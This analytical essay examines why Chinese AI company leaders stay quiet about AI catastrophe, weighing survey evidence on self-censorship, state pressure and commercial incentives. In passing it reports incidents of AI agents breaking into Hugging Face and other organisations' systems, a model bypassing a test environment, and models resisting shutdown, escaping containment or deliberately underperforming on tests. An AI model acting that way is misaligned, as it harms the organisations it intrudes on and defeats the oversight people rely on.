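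The largest recent effort is a 2024 study by Carter, Carter and Schick, which Hickel reviews in *Support for government in China*. It ran two online surveys, in June and November 2020, each of about 2,000 people matched to the census by age, gender, income and province. In June, 94% said they supported Xi Jinping when asked directly, while the list method put his support at 65–70%. The questions about protest are closer to the executives' situation. Only 8% of the people who said they would not protest gave fear as the reason when asked directly, but the list method suggested that fear kept nearly 40% of all respondents from protesting.

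Some researchers think these gaps are overestimated. Hickel points out that list questions are harder to answer, and that the resulting mistakes may outweigh the lies that list questions are meant to prevent. He also cites tests of how quickly people pair the government with good or bad words, which found about as much trust as direct questions did. But people take these tests on a computer, and may not feel anonymous doing so. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) cites recent evidence that people in autocracies falsify their preferences less than scholars commonly assume.

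*Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* reports that people overstated their support for the regime by 14.2 points on average across 21 studies of autocracies. Some estimates for China are higher and others lower, but even under the highest, most respondents give the same answer whether they are asked directly or indirectly. So hidden disagreement in China is common enough to take seriously, but silence alone isn't enough reason to assume it.

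### From citizens to executives

Some survey results suggest that executives would hide more than the average citizen. Robinson and Tannenberg found the largest gaps among wealthy, urban, female and younger people. Nicholson and Huang found that people with high incomes overstated their trust in government, while people with low incomes did not. They had expected this because the well-off have more to lose. *Online Repression and Self-Censorship*, which analyses a survey of 10,216 people in eight Southeast Asian countries, reports that richer, politically engaged social media users were less likely to express political opinions where online repression was most severe. Company founders are even richer than the wealthy people in these surveys, and they speak under their own names.

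But the surveys asked about leaders and the political system, not AI, and the gap varied widely by topic. In Nicholson and Huang's survey, it was 5.3 points for trust in local government and 22.6 points for the removal of the presidential term limit, which had happened only weeks earlier. AI catastrophe could be as harmless a topic as trust in local government or as sensitive as the term limit.

The term-limit question also offered a neutral answer, which is the closest the surveys come to an executive who says nothing. By the list method, only 44.2% of the people who chose that answer supported the change, and Nicholson and Huang concluded that most of them tacitly opposed it. The estimate is so close to half that it only suggests this, but it does show how a neutral answer can conceal a view.

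Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, offer a way to judge a new topic. They argue that people misreport a sensitive view only if four conditions hold:

- They have an audience in mind.
- They believe that this audience can find out what they answered.
- They believe that the audience prefers a particular answer.
- They expect to pay a price for giving a different one.

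A Chinese executive speaking on stage plainly meets the first two conditions, with officials as the audience. It is less clear which answer officials prefer. They have dismissed American alarm as fearmongering, but the state also plans for loss of control over AI. An executive who cannot tell what officials want may keep quiet to be safe. The conditions require only that the executive expects officials to punish a warning, whether or not they would.

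Researchers can't settle this by running a list experiment on the executives themselves, because the method needs very large samples. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment would need 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. Their formula gives a standard error of about 42 percentage points for a sample of 20 executives, assuming half are worried and answers to the other list items resemble those in a typical study. The result would be compatible with almost none of the executives being worried, or almost all.

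### How the causes can combine

In the simplest mixture, fear silences some executives and low concern silences others. If five of the 20 executives are worried, two of those five are willing to speak, and one of the two gets an occasion, then one executive speaks, just as before. If speech became safe, this group would produce two or three speakers, compared with five in the frightened group and one in the unworried group. An observer who saw this modest rise would be right not to attribute all of the silence to fear alone or to low concern alone.

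Political and commercial reasons for silence can also add up within one person. Suppose that speaking out is worth three points to a somewhat worried executive, but carries two points of political risk and two of lost sales. The executive would speak despite either drawback alone, but not despite both. One analyst could attribute the silence to politics and another to business, and both would be right. Removing either drawback would be enough for the executive to speak, so a small political relaxation could have a surprisingly large effect.

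The opposite happens when each cause is enough by itself. An executive who thinks the danger is imaginary, and who would be too frightened to mention it anyway, would give a warning only if the fear went away and something also convinced them that the danger was real. An observer who saw the fear lifted and heard nothing new could easily conclude, wrongly, that fear had never mattered. Its effect would become visible only if the executive later changed their mind about the danger.

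Political constraint can also lead to low concern. Kuran (1993), in *The Unthinkable and the Unthought*, argues that when a society treats a belief as unthinkable, people tend eventually to stop thinking of it at all. People base many judgements on what others around them seem to believe, and they rarely re-examine what an earlier generation treated as settled. An executive might at first avoid discussing AI catastrophe because of political pressure. After years of hearing no colleague mention it, that executive, or a younger successor, may sincerely see nothing to worry about and stay silent for that reason.

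Kuran separates "hard" beliefs, which rest on a person's own observation and analysis, from "soft" ones, which rest only on what others appear to think. If silence does make people less concerned, the effect should be strongest among managers who know the danger only from conversation and weakest among engineers who have watched a model deceive its testers. Foreign debate also counteracts any such effect. Many Chinese researchers, especially younger ones, follow the arguments about AI risk on X and other international platforms, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* Modern chatbots are also only a few years old, so one generation has had little time to pass its silence on to the next.

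Evidence about timing could test whether silence has reduced executives' worry about AI catastrophe. Silence may have had this effect if the same people expressed worry in early interviews or private letters and lost it as public discussion narrowed, but not if they were unconcerned from the start. If silence did reduce their worry, a lasting relaxation of political pressure should bring few warnings at first and more as executives begin to hear one another's doubts.

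### What would count against a mixture

It is easy to believe that both fear and low concern keep executives silent, because some mixture of the two fits almost any evidence. This explanation is worth testing only if it means that each accounts for a sizeable share of the silence, since either part of that claim could be false.

The low-concern explanation would be weakened if officials clearly opened the subject and nearly every leading executive then gave a detailed warning of their own. Leaks showing that companies which had said nothing had been studying loss of control for years would be stronger evidence against it. The fear explanation would be weakened if officials had discussed the danger openly for a year or two and the executives still had nothing to add, whether at home, abroad or in retirement. But executives could be both unworried and afraid, so one would also want to see what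 happened after a serious scare, such as a Chinese model breaking out of its test environment. If leaders whose own engineers were alarmed then began to talk about it freely, that would show fear had not been holding them back.

Comparing companies could also help. If political constraint and low concern both contribute, executives should say less about catastrophe at companies where the state has more leverage and at companies where consumer products matter more. If only one of these patterns appeared, the explanation behind the other would look weaker. The patterns will be hard to separate with nine companies, because Alibaba and Tencent are heavily exposed to regulators and also focused on selling to consumers.

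## How much can political pressure explain?

The Chinese state can badly hurt an AI company that displeases it. Officials decide whether a chatbot may go on sale, which subjects it must avoid, whether the company's executives may leave the country and whether a foreign firm may buy it. An executive considering a public warning about AI catastrophe has to weigh these powers, even if no official has ever objected to such a warning.

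### What the state can do to a company

The Chinese government has power over AI companies before their products reach the public. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a company whose chatbot could sway public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. A delay would hurt Moonshot or MiniMax more than Alibaba, because they depend on their models for income.

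The content rules require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that the authorities consider a threat to national security or social stability, as Wang notes. These rules are so vague that no company can be sure it complies, and a regulator who wants to find a fault probably can. The rules may also get stricter. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says she expects more testing of models before release and tighter limits on what companies may publish.

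The authorities can also stop people and money from leaving the country. When Meta tried to buy the Chinese AI company Manus, the authorities barred Manus executives from going abroad while they investigated the sale, then blocked it on national security grounds. The state also hands out subsidies, research grants, government contracts and loans from state-backed lenders, which a company can lose without anyone announcing a punishment.

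These powers discourage warnings about AI, though none was designed to, because an official who dislikes a speech can use them to retaliate over an unrelated matter. Suppose a founder's company is worth $20 billion, and the founder sees a one-in-200 chance that a frank speech about catastrophe will lead officials to destroy half of that value. The expected loss is $10 billion / 200, or $50 million. The speech would earn the company nothing comparable and is unlikely to change the course of AI. So even a founder who thinks punishment very unlikely has good reason to keep quiet.

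### Jack Ma, Manus and the censored critics

Jack Ma's case is the best-known warning to Chinese founders. In October 2020 he told a financial forum in Shanghai that regulators were stifling innovation. Ten days later the authorities halted what would have been the largest stock market listing ever, that of Ant Group, the payments company he had founded. Ma appeared in a video for rural teachers in January 2021, then largely kept out of public view until he attended a meeting between Xi and business leaders in February 2025. Wang's description of a five-year disappearance is therefore a little too strong.

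Founders can learn from Ma's case that wealth and fame are no protection, and that officials may react to a single speech. But Ma was attacking regulators, not warning that his own product was dangerous. The Manus executives had tried to sell a Chinese AI company to an American one, and had made no controversial speech. Their case shows that the state regards AI companies as national assets, but it is weak evidence about which opinions the state will tolerate.

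Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is a more relevant case because she criticised a technology, although it was the state's own surveillance technology. She objected in 2019 to facial recognition in the Beijing subway, and more recently to a planned national system of online identification. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her.

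Censors have also removed articles about AI. Wang lists articles urging the government to allow foreign AI tools, asking whether China was becoming an "AI island", and warning that AI would lower the quality of creative work. Those on creative work best support the constraint reading, since their writers were apparently only criticising a technology's effects. Yet Chinese media widely discussed a court's ruling that a company could not lawfully dismiss a worker because AI had taken over the job. Both subjects concern harm to people's work, but the ruling may have been treated differently because it showed the state dealing with the problem, while the writers only complained about it.

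These cases don't clearly show whether a founder can safely talk about human extinction, because none of the people involved had warned that AI could escape human control.

### Does control explain the quiet?

Wang's argument starts with a 2017 plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Xi's 2025 call for the government to mobilise national resources to spread AI through the economy. The state censors views that conflict with these goals. It has also crushed the independent organisations, labour activists and human rights lawyers who might have turned private doubts into public pressure. Wang concludes that the quiet in China's AI debate does not prove agreement. She applies this to company leaders too, who she thinks have learned to leave the largest questions about AI to the state.

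There is little reason to doubt Wang's account of the state's ambitions or its repression, but it is less clear how much of the public's enthusiasm for AI is false. She cites a KPMG survey of 47 countries in which 69% of Chinese respondents, but only 35% of Americans, said AI's benefits outweighed its risks. People in autocracies overstate their support for the regime by about 14 points on average. If Chinese respondents exaggerated their enthusiasm for AI by as much, the true figure would be 55%. If they exaggerated it by 25 points, near the top of the estimates for China, the true figure would be 44%, still nine points above the American one.

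This correction is rough because it uses numbers from questions about political leaders. It also accounts only for people who hide their doubts. Censorship can make people sincerely enthusiastic by keeping bad news from them, and a survey that drew more honest answers would not detect that effect.

Wang's evidence about executives is mostly their behaviour. She points out that Liang Wenfeng rarely grants interviews and that Chinese founders don't present themselves as larger than their work. This fits her account but can't confirm it, because this behaviour is part of the silence she is trying to explain. She quotes the technology analyst Afra Wang: "The companies build. The state then decides what it has been built for." A founder could resent that division of labour or be happy with it. Both attitudes would explain why Chinese founders don't write essays on the future of civilisation, without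 implying that they are secretly afraid of AI.

Wang's argument about civil society may matter more for executives than the argument about punishment. In America, parents sue chatbot companies, campaigners publish accusations and journalists demand a response, so executives have to talk about danger. Few people in China can force a founder to answer such questions. A founder who was worried about AI but unafraid of officials might still say nothing because nobody asks. Politics would still be a cause of that silence, because it would have reduced the occasions to speak, even if it hadn't made the founder less willing to. Letting founders speak freely would then achieve little until others were also free to question them.

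Fear can explain the silence only if executives also believe that officials would treat a warning about catastrophe as a challenge to the state. Wang mentions loss of control as a reason for the two governments to cooperate, but names nobody the authorities punished for talking about it. Officials' own statements are the best evidence of whether the subject is forbidden.

### Officials raise the subject themselves

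Chinese officials have warned about losing control of AI since at least 2023. Most of the statements in the table come from MIRI's collection, which is not a balanced sample of what Chinese officials say about AI because MIRI set out to collect signs that China is willing to cooperate. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the first two safety frameworks and the rules for AI agents. *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong, summarises the *Qiushi* article.

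| Date | Speaker or document | Content |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun, ambassador to the United Nations | AI must not become a "runaway wild horse", and people must be able to press a stop button |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, signed by China, the United States and others | Many AI risks are international and need international cooperation |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework | Future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control |
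| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang, vice premier, at Davos | Reckless competition between countries could bring a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence before it seeks power |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | "Operational loss of control" is a security risk, and users should keep the final say |
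| July 2026 | Xi Jinping, at WAIC | AI must always remain under human control |
| September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | AI's self-improvement may outrun human control, and models may deceive or disobey people |
| November 2026 | *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal | An "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival |

Some of this was diplomacy. Zhang was addressing the UN Security Council, and Ding was at the World Economic Forum in Switzerland, where he called for rules under the United Nations to make AI "Ali Baba's treasure cave" rather than a "Pandora's Box". A founder in Hangzhou could reasonably have doubted that people in China were allowed to say what officials told foreigners.

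The frameworks are harder to dismiss in this way because their main readers are Chinese regulators and companies. They come from TC260, a standards body under the CAC, and are not binding. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points out that TC260 released version 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than waiting a week for the UN General Assembly. The drafters warned that extremists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They also proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" to deal with loss of control in extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor who wrote an official explainer, considered the attention to such extreme risks one of the most important changes.

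Sheehan and Singer also found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgments, so two of the nine companies whose leaders say so little about catastrophe contributed to a government-backed document that discusses it. This doesn't show what Eddie Wu or Eric Xu think, and the companies' experts may have worked on other parts of the document. But a Chinese company can evidently take part in work on the subject without getting into trouble.

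Version 3.0 is even closer to the American worries. It says that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that the speed and direction of this "may exceed human anticipation and control". It also discusses industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, broke out of containment or deliberately did badly on tests.

Xi's speech in July 2026 endorsed the subject at the highest political level. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes for DigiChina that it was his first known reference to loss of control (失控) over AI specifically. At a Politburo meeting in January, he had raised the danger about future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says Chinese leaders used to mention safety in passing or at the end of their speeches, while Xi gave it a prominent place.

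What Xi meant is less certain. Arcesati notes that "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology, and she isn't convinced that the leadership worries about AI systems developing the wrong goals. The same week, *Qiushi* published an essay, Wen (2026), whose title, *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always remain a human tool"), could cover anything from chatbot addiction to a machine takeover.

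The official commentaries on the speech were milder than the speech. Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), from the state news agency, put risk awareness and control second among Xi's four points, after openness and innovation. Xi had compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Qiushi's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) explained the image two days later, and the dangers it named were biased algorithms, information bubbles, the misuse of data and wider gaps in development. A company head who followed this commentary could discuss AI safety at length without mentioning catastrophe.

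*Qiushi*'s website published a much blunter article on 24 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), compared the agents to a student who climbs out of an exam room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. Zhong made the case much as American safety researchers do, describing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that covers the planet in paperclips and reporting that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel prize-winning AI pioneer, had put the chance of a complete loss of control at 10% to 20%. After giving Yann LeCun's objections, Zhong wrote that more and more people see the risk as real, not science fiction.

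The article in *Qiushi* itself came four months later. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But some readers may take the article as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy, and it didn't call for a slowdown.

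Chinese news outlets also report warnings from other people. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a Global Times story from 10 September about three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. In July, the scientist Zeng Yi told a forum in Beijing that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction had always existed. The Chinese news site Guancha made the remark its headline (*AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在*, 2026).

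So the subject isn't taboo, and since July 2026 an executive who said that AI must never escape human control would have been repeating Xi. Political pressure more easily explains silence before then, because executives had less official cover. In 2023 a cautious founder could cite only diplomats' speeches, and in 2024 and 2025 mainly two technical documents.

### What may still be dangerous to say

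Being allowed to discuss a danger doesn't necessarily mean being allowed to say anything about it. Official texts treat loss of control as a real risk, but they also assign responsibility and prescribe a response. Zhong blamed the OpenAI incident on America's market-led approach to AI, and criticised the European Union for regulating so strictly that innovation suffers. Zhong argued that governance should speed up while AI development continues, and that the world's leading companies should proceed prudently but nobody should refuse to build.

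Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was concerned about the regime's safety in his September essay. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that he listed six main risks, including a threat to the security of the political system. He warned that hostile use of AI could endanger political, institutional and ideological security (Business Standard, *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability*, 2026). He also named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as possible threats to China's critical infrastructure.

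Chen runs an intelligence service with wide powers of detention. If his ministry's first concern is political stability, a founder may worry that frightening the public about AI will look destabilizing. The essay shows founders that a speech about AI can easily become a matter of state security, even though it doesn't forbid anyone to speak about extinction.

The foreign ministry seemed to give a more direct warning the next day. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance of AI. Out of context, this sounds like a rebuke to anyone who talks of catastrophe, but Guo may have been objecting to fear of China more than to fear of AI. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), a Global Times report, presents his words as a response to Dario Amodei's view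 that democracies should slow down only as far as they can while keeping their lead over China.

The same report described several alarming incidents at American labs, including four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and did not suggest that any were exaggerated. It also argued that the winner of an AI race would not escape the risks. Twelve days after Guo's remark, the foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to Donald Trump's adoption of the term "super intelligence" (CNA, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*, 2026). The "fearmongering" episode is therefore weaker evidence of a ban on expressing alarm than it first appears.

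Even the idea of slowing down has appeared in the Communist Party's main newspaper. In a January 2026 interview with People's Daily, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), Zeng Yi said it was better to slow down slightly and lay solid foundations for safety than to rush and lead humanity into a danger it could not recover from. China Daily published an English version in February, *Superintelligence development* (2026), with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry".

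Zeng is a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, though, and he spoke in terms that suited the government. His interviewer had just complained that some developed countries were developing AI at full speed. In the People's Daily text, Zeng said that countries with advanced technology had a particular duty not to develop superintelligence blindly, and he recommended China's governance initiative to the world. By contrast, a founder who said that Alibaba or DeepSeek should train its next model more slowly would be questioning what the government has asked Chinese companies to do.

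The table ranks statements an executive might make by how much official backing they have. The risks are estimates based on the cases above, because the authorities have not published a list of what executives may say about AI.

| Possible statement | Nearest precedent | Probable risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI must stay under human control | Xi at WAIC, July 2026 | Very low |
| American AI has already escaped control | Zhong on *Qiushi*'s website, July 2026 | Very low |
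| AI could threaten human survival | *Qiushi*, November 2026 | Low now, less clear earlier |
| The world should slow down slightly for safety | Zeng in People's Daily, January 2026 | Moderate, since Zeng runs no AI company |
| Our own next model could escape control | None of the cases above | Unclear, possibly high |
| China should join the slowdown Amodei proposes | State media attacked the proposal | High |
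| The government is handling AI badly | Lao's suspended account | Very high |

Moonshot's executives had an obvious occasion to talk about their own models in August 2026, when Kimi K3 bypassed a closed test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, as The Straits Times reported. Presenting this as a warning would have invited regulators to inspect the company and given American politicians an argument for restricting Chinese models. A Chinese founder could expect trouble from two governments for saying what Sam Altman said in July about OpenAI's escaped agents.

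### Where the explanation works and where it falls short

Political pressure explains well why no Chinese counterpart joined when four American rivals called for a slowdown in September 2026. Supporting the call would have meant siding against the Chinese foreign ministry with Amodei, who wanted to keep China behind. Political pressure also explains why Chinese executives don't publicly criticise their government's AI policy, as Amodei criticises America's, and why DeepSeek, which reportedly needs Beijing's approval to deal with the media, says little publicly on any subject.

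Political pressure may also help explain why Chinese executives seldom ridicule the idea of catastrophe as Jensen Huang does. After Xi's speech, doing so would come close to contradicting him. The pressure can therefore keep executives from voicing doubts about catastrophe as well as fears of it.

Fear of punishment does not explain why a worried executive would avoid even the safest statements. Suppose the founder of the $20 billion company had a one in 100,000 chance of losing half its value for quoting Xi on human control. The expected loss would fall from $50 million to $100,000. Quoting him might even be profitable. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who attended WAIC in 2026, described officials giving policy guidance from the stage that companies "may benefit from aligning with". If executives still avoid discussing loss of control under these conditions, they are more likely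 to be uninterested in the subject, unconvinced of the danger or never asked about it than afraid of punishment.

Public warnings by Chinese scientists also weaken the case that political pressure explains executives' silence. Zeng signed both the 2023 call for a pause in giant AI experiments and that year's statement on extinction, and has since become one of the leaders of CnAISDA, the country's AI safety institute. The computer scientist Andrew Yao, another of its leaders, warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people, and called for attention to "existential risks". These warnings evidently did not end either man's career. Founders have more to lose, because officials can halt their companies' stock market listings, and the government may want scientists to talk about risk and companies to build. These differences could justify more caution among founders, but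 hardly complete silence.

Chinese companies also talk openly about recursive self-improvement. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. Government advisers wrote in Framework 3.0 that self-improvement might escape human control. A Zhipu executive who repeated their warning would cast doubt on the company's plans, and political caution could well explain why nobody does. But a worried executive could make the same point at little risk by talking about OpenAI's agents, as Zhong did on the Party journal's website.

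## How much can an application-first business culture explain?

Chinese AI executives may say little about catastrophe because the people their companies have to please, from app users to mayors, want to hear about other subjects. Fear of punishment is a poor explanation, since Xi Jinping has raised the subject himself.

### Who rewards an AI company, and for what

In *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (The New York Times, 2026; republished in shorter form by DT Next), Beijing correspondent Vivian Wang attributes the focus on applications to competition for users among companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Meituan. Most of the leading chatbots are free, and companies have given away cash and luxury cars to get people to download their apps. They have also put AI assistants into the maps and shopping apps that people already use. Companies competing for users in these ways have little reason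 to warn them that future versions could be deadly.

These users bring in little money. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects observations from the Shanghai conference for the Asia Society, an American institution. Alvin Wang Graylin, who wrote the part on the labs, found that text models and general assistants earn little inside China. Video generation is the exception, and most of the labs' growth now comes from customers abroad.

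Low prices are part of the reason. Liang Wenfeng told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek charges developers enough to recover the cost of its servers in ten months, according to the unconfirmed transcript in Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026). He thought costs at Alibaba or Tencent were probably several times higher. At DeepSeek's prices, a rival that needed four times as much hardware for the same output would take 40 months to recover the cost. A company might write off a server over three years, so managers at such a rival would have to think about costs constantly.

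Chinese executives also emphasize applications when they speak to investors. At a June 2026 summit that Hong Kong's stock exchange held in Shenzhen, Chi Zhang of Alibaba's cloud business said Chinese models were only "100 days behind" American ones, but that China's biggest advantage was in applications (Shen (2026), in *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*).

Local officials matter because they can offer a company office space, some computing power and, most valuable, access to city and provincial leaders. Graylin says superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. A company's worry about extinction doesn't help leaders on any of these, and a frightening speech by a local founder could count against them on social stability.

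The central government also set targets in its AI+ plan of August 2025, for the spread of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The New York Times describes both figures as shares of Chinese society, and *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the second as a share of the economy, but either of those goals would be harder to achieve than the plan's own. The five-year plan that followed in March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous five-year plan.

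The AI+ plan is about using AI roughly as it is now. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, has pointed out that it doesn't present AGI as the cause of the changes it describes and contains little about frontier development. An executive can show support for the plan by talking about hospitals and factories, without having any view on what happens when machines become smarter than people.

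### "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled"

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, thinks China and the United States want different things from AI. In the podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (Hass, Chan and Edelman, 2026), he called China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He meant that the Chinese see AI as a powerful technology to build into manufacturing, medicine and government services, much as they did with computers and the internet, and are less focused on the prospect of AGI, a machine that can match people at every mental task. He told a congressional committee in April 2026 that achieving AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers (Chan, 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*).

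In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan argues that Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. One cause is government policy, and another is a shortage of advanced chips and money, which gives companies that can't win on computing power good reason to compete on something else. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

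This difference in aims could make catastrophe seem less relevant. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually through the economy, as the internet did, may see no turning point at which people would lose control of AI.

Chan's account is more convincing about officials than about the heads of AI companies. He names Liang and Alibaba's Eddie Wu as exceptions, but there are others. AGI has been Zhipu's long-term goal since its founding, according to Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*. In January 2026, Zhipu and Tsinghua University held the AGI-Next summit, where Zhipu's Tang Jie and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin spoke alongside leading researchers from Alibaba and Tencent (ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026)). So at least four of the nine companies talk about wanting to build AGI.

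### AGI as a competent worker

The AGI that Chinese labs want to build may be less dramatic than the term sounds to an American. Graylin found that they define it as AI that is "smart enough to do human work" and see it as one long-term goal among several. In the Zhipu interview, AI similarly counts as AGI once it reaches the average human level across a wide range of abilities. Graylin's finding comes from conversations at one conference, so it shows how people in the industry tend to talk and not what every lab believes.

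People who think of AGI as a competent worker will naturally ask what it costs, whose job it takes and who is responsible for its mistakes. The DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli's fear that AI will take over all work and shake society is what one would expect from someone who thinks this way. AGI at an average human level also sounds safe, because billions of people are already at roughly that level and supervising them is a familiar problem. The Americans who fear loss of control are mostly thinking of systems much more capable than their supervisors.

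But OpenAI's 2018 charter also defines AGI in terms of work, as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable tasks, and Sam Altman has still warned of extinction. The practical definition doesn't rule out danger, because developing AI is itself human work. An executive who starts from that definition can still come to discuss recursive self-improvement, as Liang and Wu both have in public or leaked remarks. This makes them good tests of whether a focus on applications explains the silence about catastrophe.

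### Liang Wenfeng's main line

Liang is more focused on AGI than on products. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) reported that when his hedge fund named its new AI company DeepSeek in May 2023, it said the company would pursue real human-level AI. Three years later he told investors that AGI was DeepSeek's one main line of work and everything else was a by-product, according to a Hangzhou newspaper report, *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (林, 2026).

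Liang has passed up chances to make DeepSeek a consumer business. When users flooded in during the Spring Festival of 2025, he did not spend heavily to compete with ByteDance for them. He told investors that such prizes were sesame seeds and that the watermelon was still to come. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leaked meeting, reports that the company even considered closing its consumer products. Liang wants the next model to be useful to DeepSeek's own developers first, because he thinks this is the fastest way to AGI (Phoenix's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026)).

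Liang's investors don't seem to have minded. Jiang (2026) writes in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang repeatedly stressed to them his commitment to AGI. In June DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) from backers including Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a state AI fund. Liang put in around 20 billion yuan himself. Chinese investors will evidently fund more than products, at least when the founder is already famous.

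Competition for users therefore can't explain why Liang says nothing about danger. ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the meeting. The investors could have raised them, but they asked most about training models on Chinese chips.

Political caution doesn't explain the omission well either. Liang was speaking behind closed doors, and he was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a funding round. He said that DeepSeek could get hold of "some noncompliant chips", a remark that could cause trouble in Washington, which restricts chip exports to China, and perhaps in Beijing, which wants companies to buy Chinese chips. Someone willing to say this was probably not avoiding the subject of AI risk for fear of officials. He had a reason not to alarm potential investors, but he had also told them that he was in no hurry to commercialise, so he was not simply saying whatever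 investors like to hear. The most likely explanation is that he was not thinking much about catastrophe.

### Eddie Wu's path to superintelligence

On 24 September 2025, Wu devoted his speech at Alibaba's annual cloud conference in Hangzhou to superintelligence, though he runs the kind of company one would expect to be preoccupied with users and sales. Afra Wang (2025), in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, calls it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted the idea of superintelligence.

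In the transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025), Wu describes three stages:

1. AI learns from the knowledge that people have put into writing, until it can reason and hold a conversation.
2. AI acts in the world on people's behalf, using tools and writing software. Wu thought the industry had reached this stage.
3. AI improves itself and surpasses people. It learns directly from the physical world, builds its own training infrastructure and upgrades the design of its models.

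He said AGI would free people from 80% of their routine work and that superintelligence would then solve problems in medicine, energy and even interstellar travel. He thought there might one day be more agents and robots than people.

Wu then asked how people would coexist with an intelligence greater than their own, and answered, "We are optimistic about the future." He described agents and robots working around the clock in every home and factory, and mentioned no dangers in the speech. Amodei asks much the same question, but has answered it in long essays about what could go wrong.

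A focus on applications explains this surprisingly well, because the speech was also a sales pitch. Wu was addressing developers and cloud customers. He predicted that the world might end up with only five or six giant AI cloud platforms, compared the output of AI models to electricity, and confirmed that Alibaba would spend at least 380 billion yuan on AI infrastructure over three years. Talking about superintelligence also promoted Alibaba's cloud business, because companies will need to rent a great deal of computing power if superintelligence is coming.

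He also uses the term AGI loosely. In September he called AGI inevitable, but by 7 November, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, he was describing it as already here, according to *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (Zhang, 2025). Someone who thinks AGI has already arrived without disrupting business is unlikely to find it very frightening.

A focus on applications can explain why many Chinese managers don't discuss superintelligence. It explains Wu's optimism reasonably well, since he had something to sell, but it doesn't explain Liang, who cares little for products and expects models to develop their own successors. Either he doesn't think this would be dangerous, or he thinks the danger can be dealt with later.

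### Did the state create this culture?

Politics has partly shaped this commercial culture. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how regulation and censorship protected Chinese internet companies from their main Western competitors, which let the Chinese companies spread AI products quickly at home. The state also supplied capital. Between 2013 and 2018, governments in China set up an average of 238 venture capital funds a year, and the 2017 national AI plan directed this funding system towards AI. Chinese leaders at the time mostly thought of AI as a set of applications, such as facial recognition and industrial automation.

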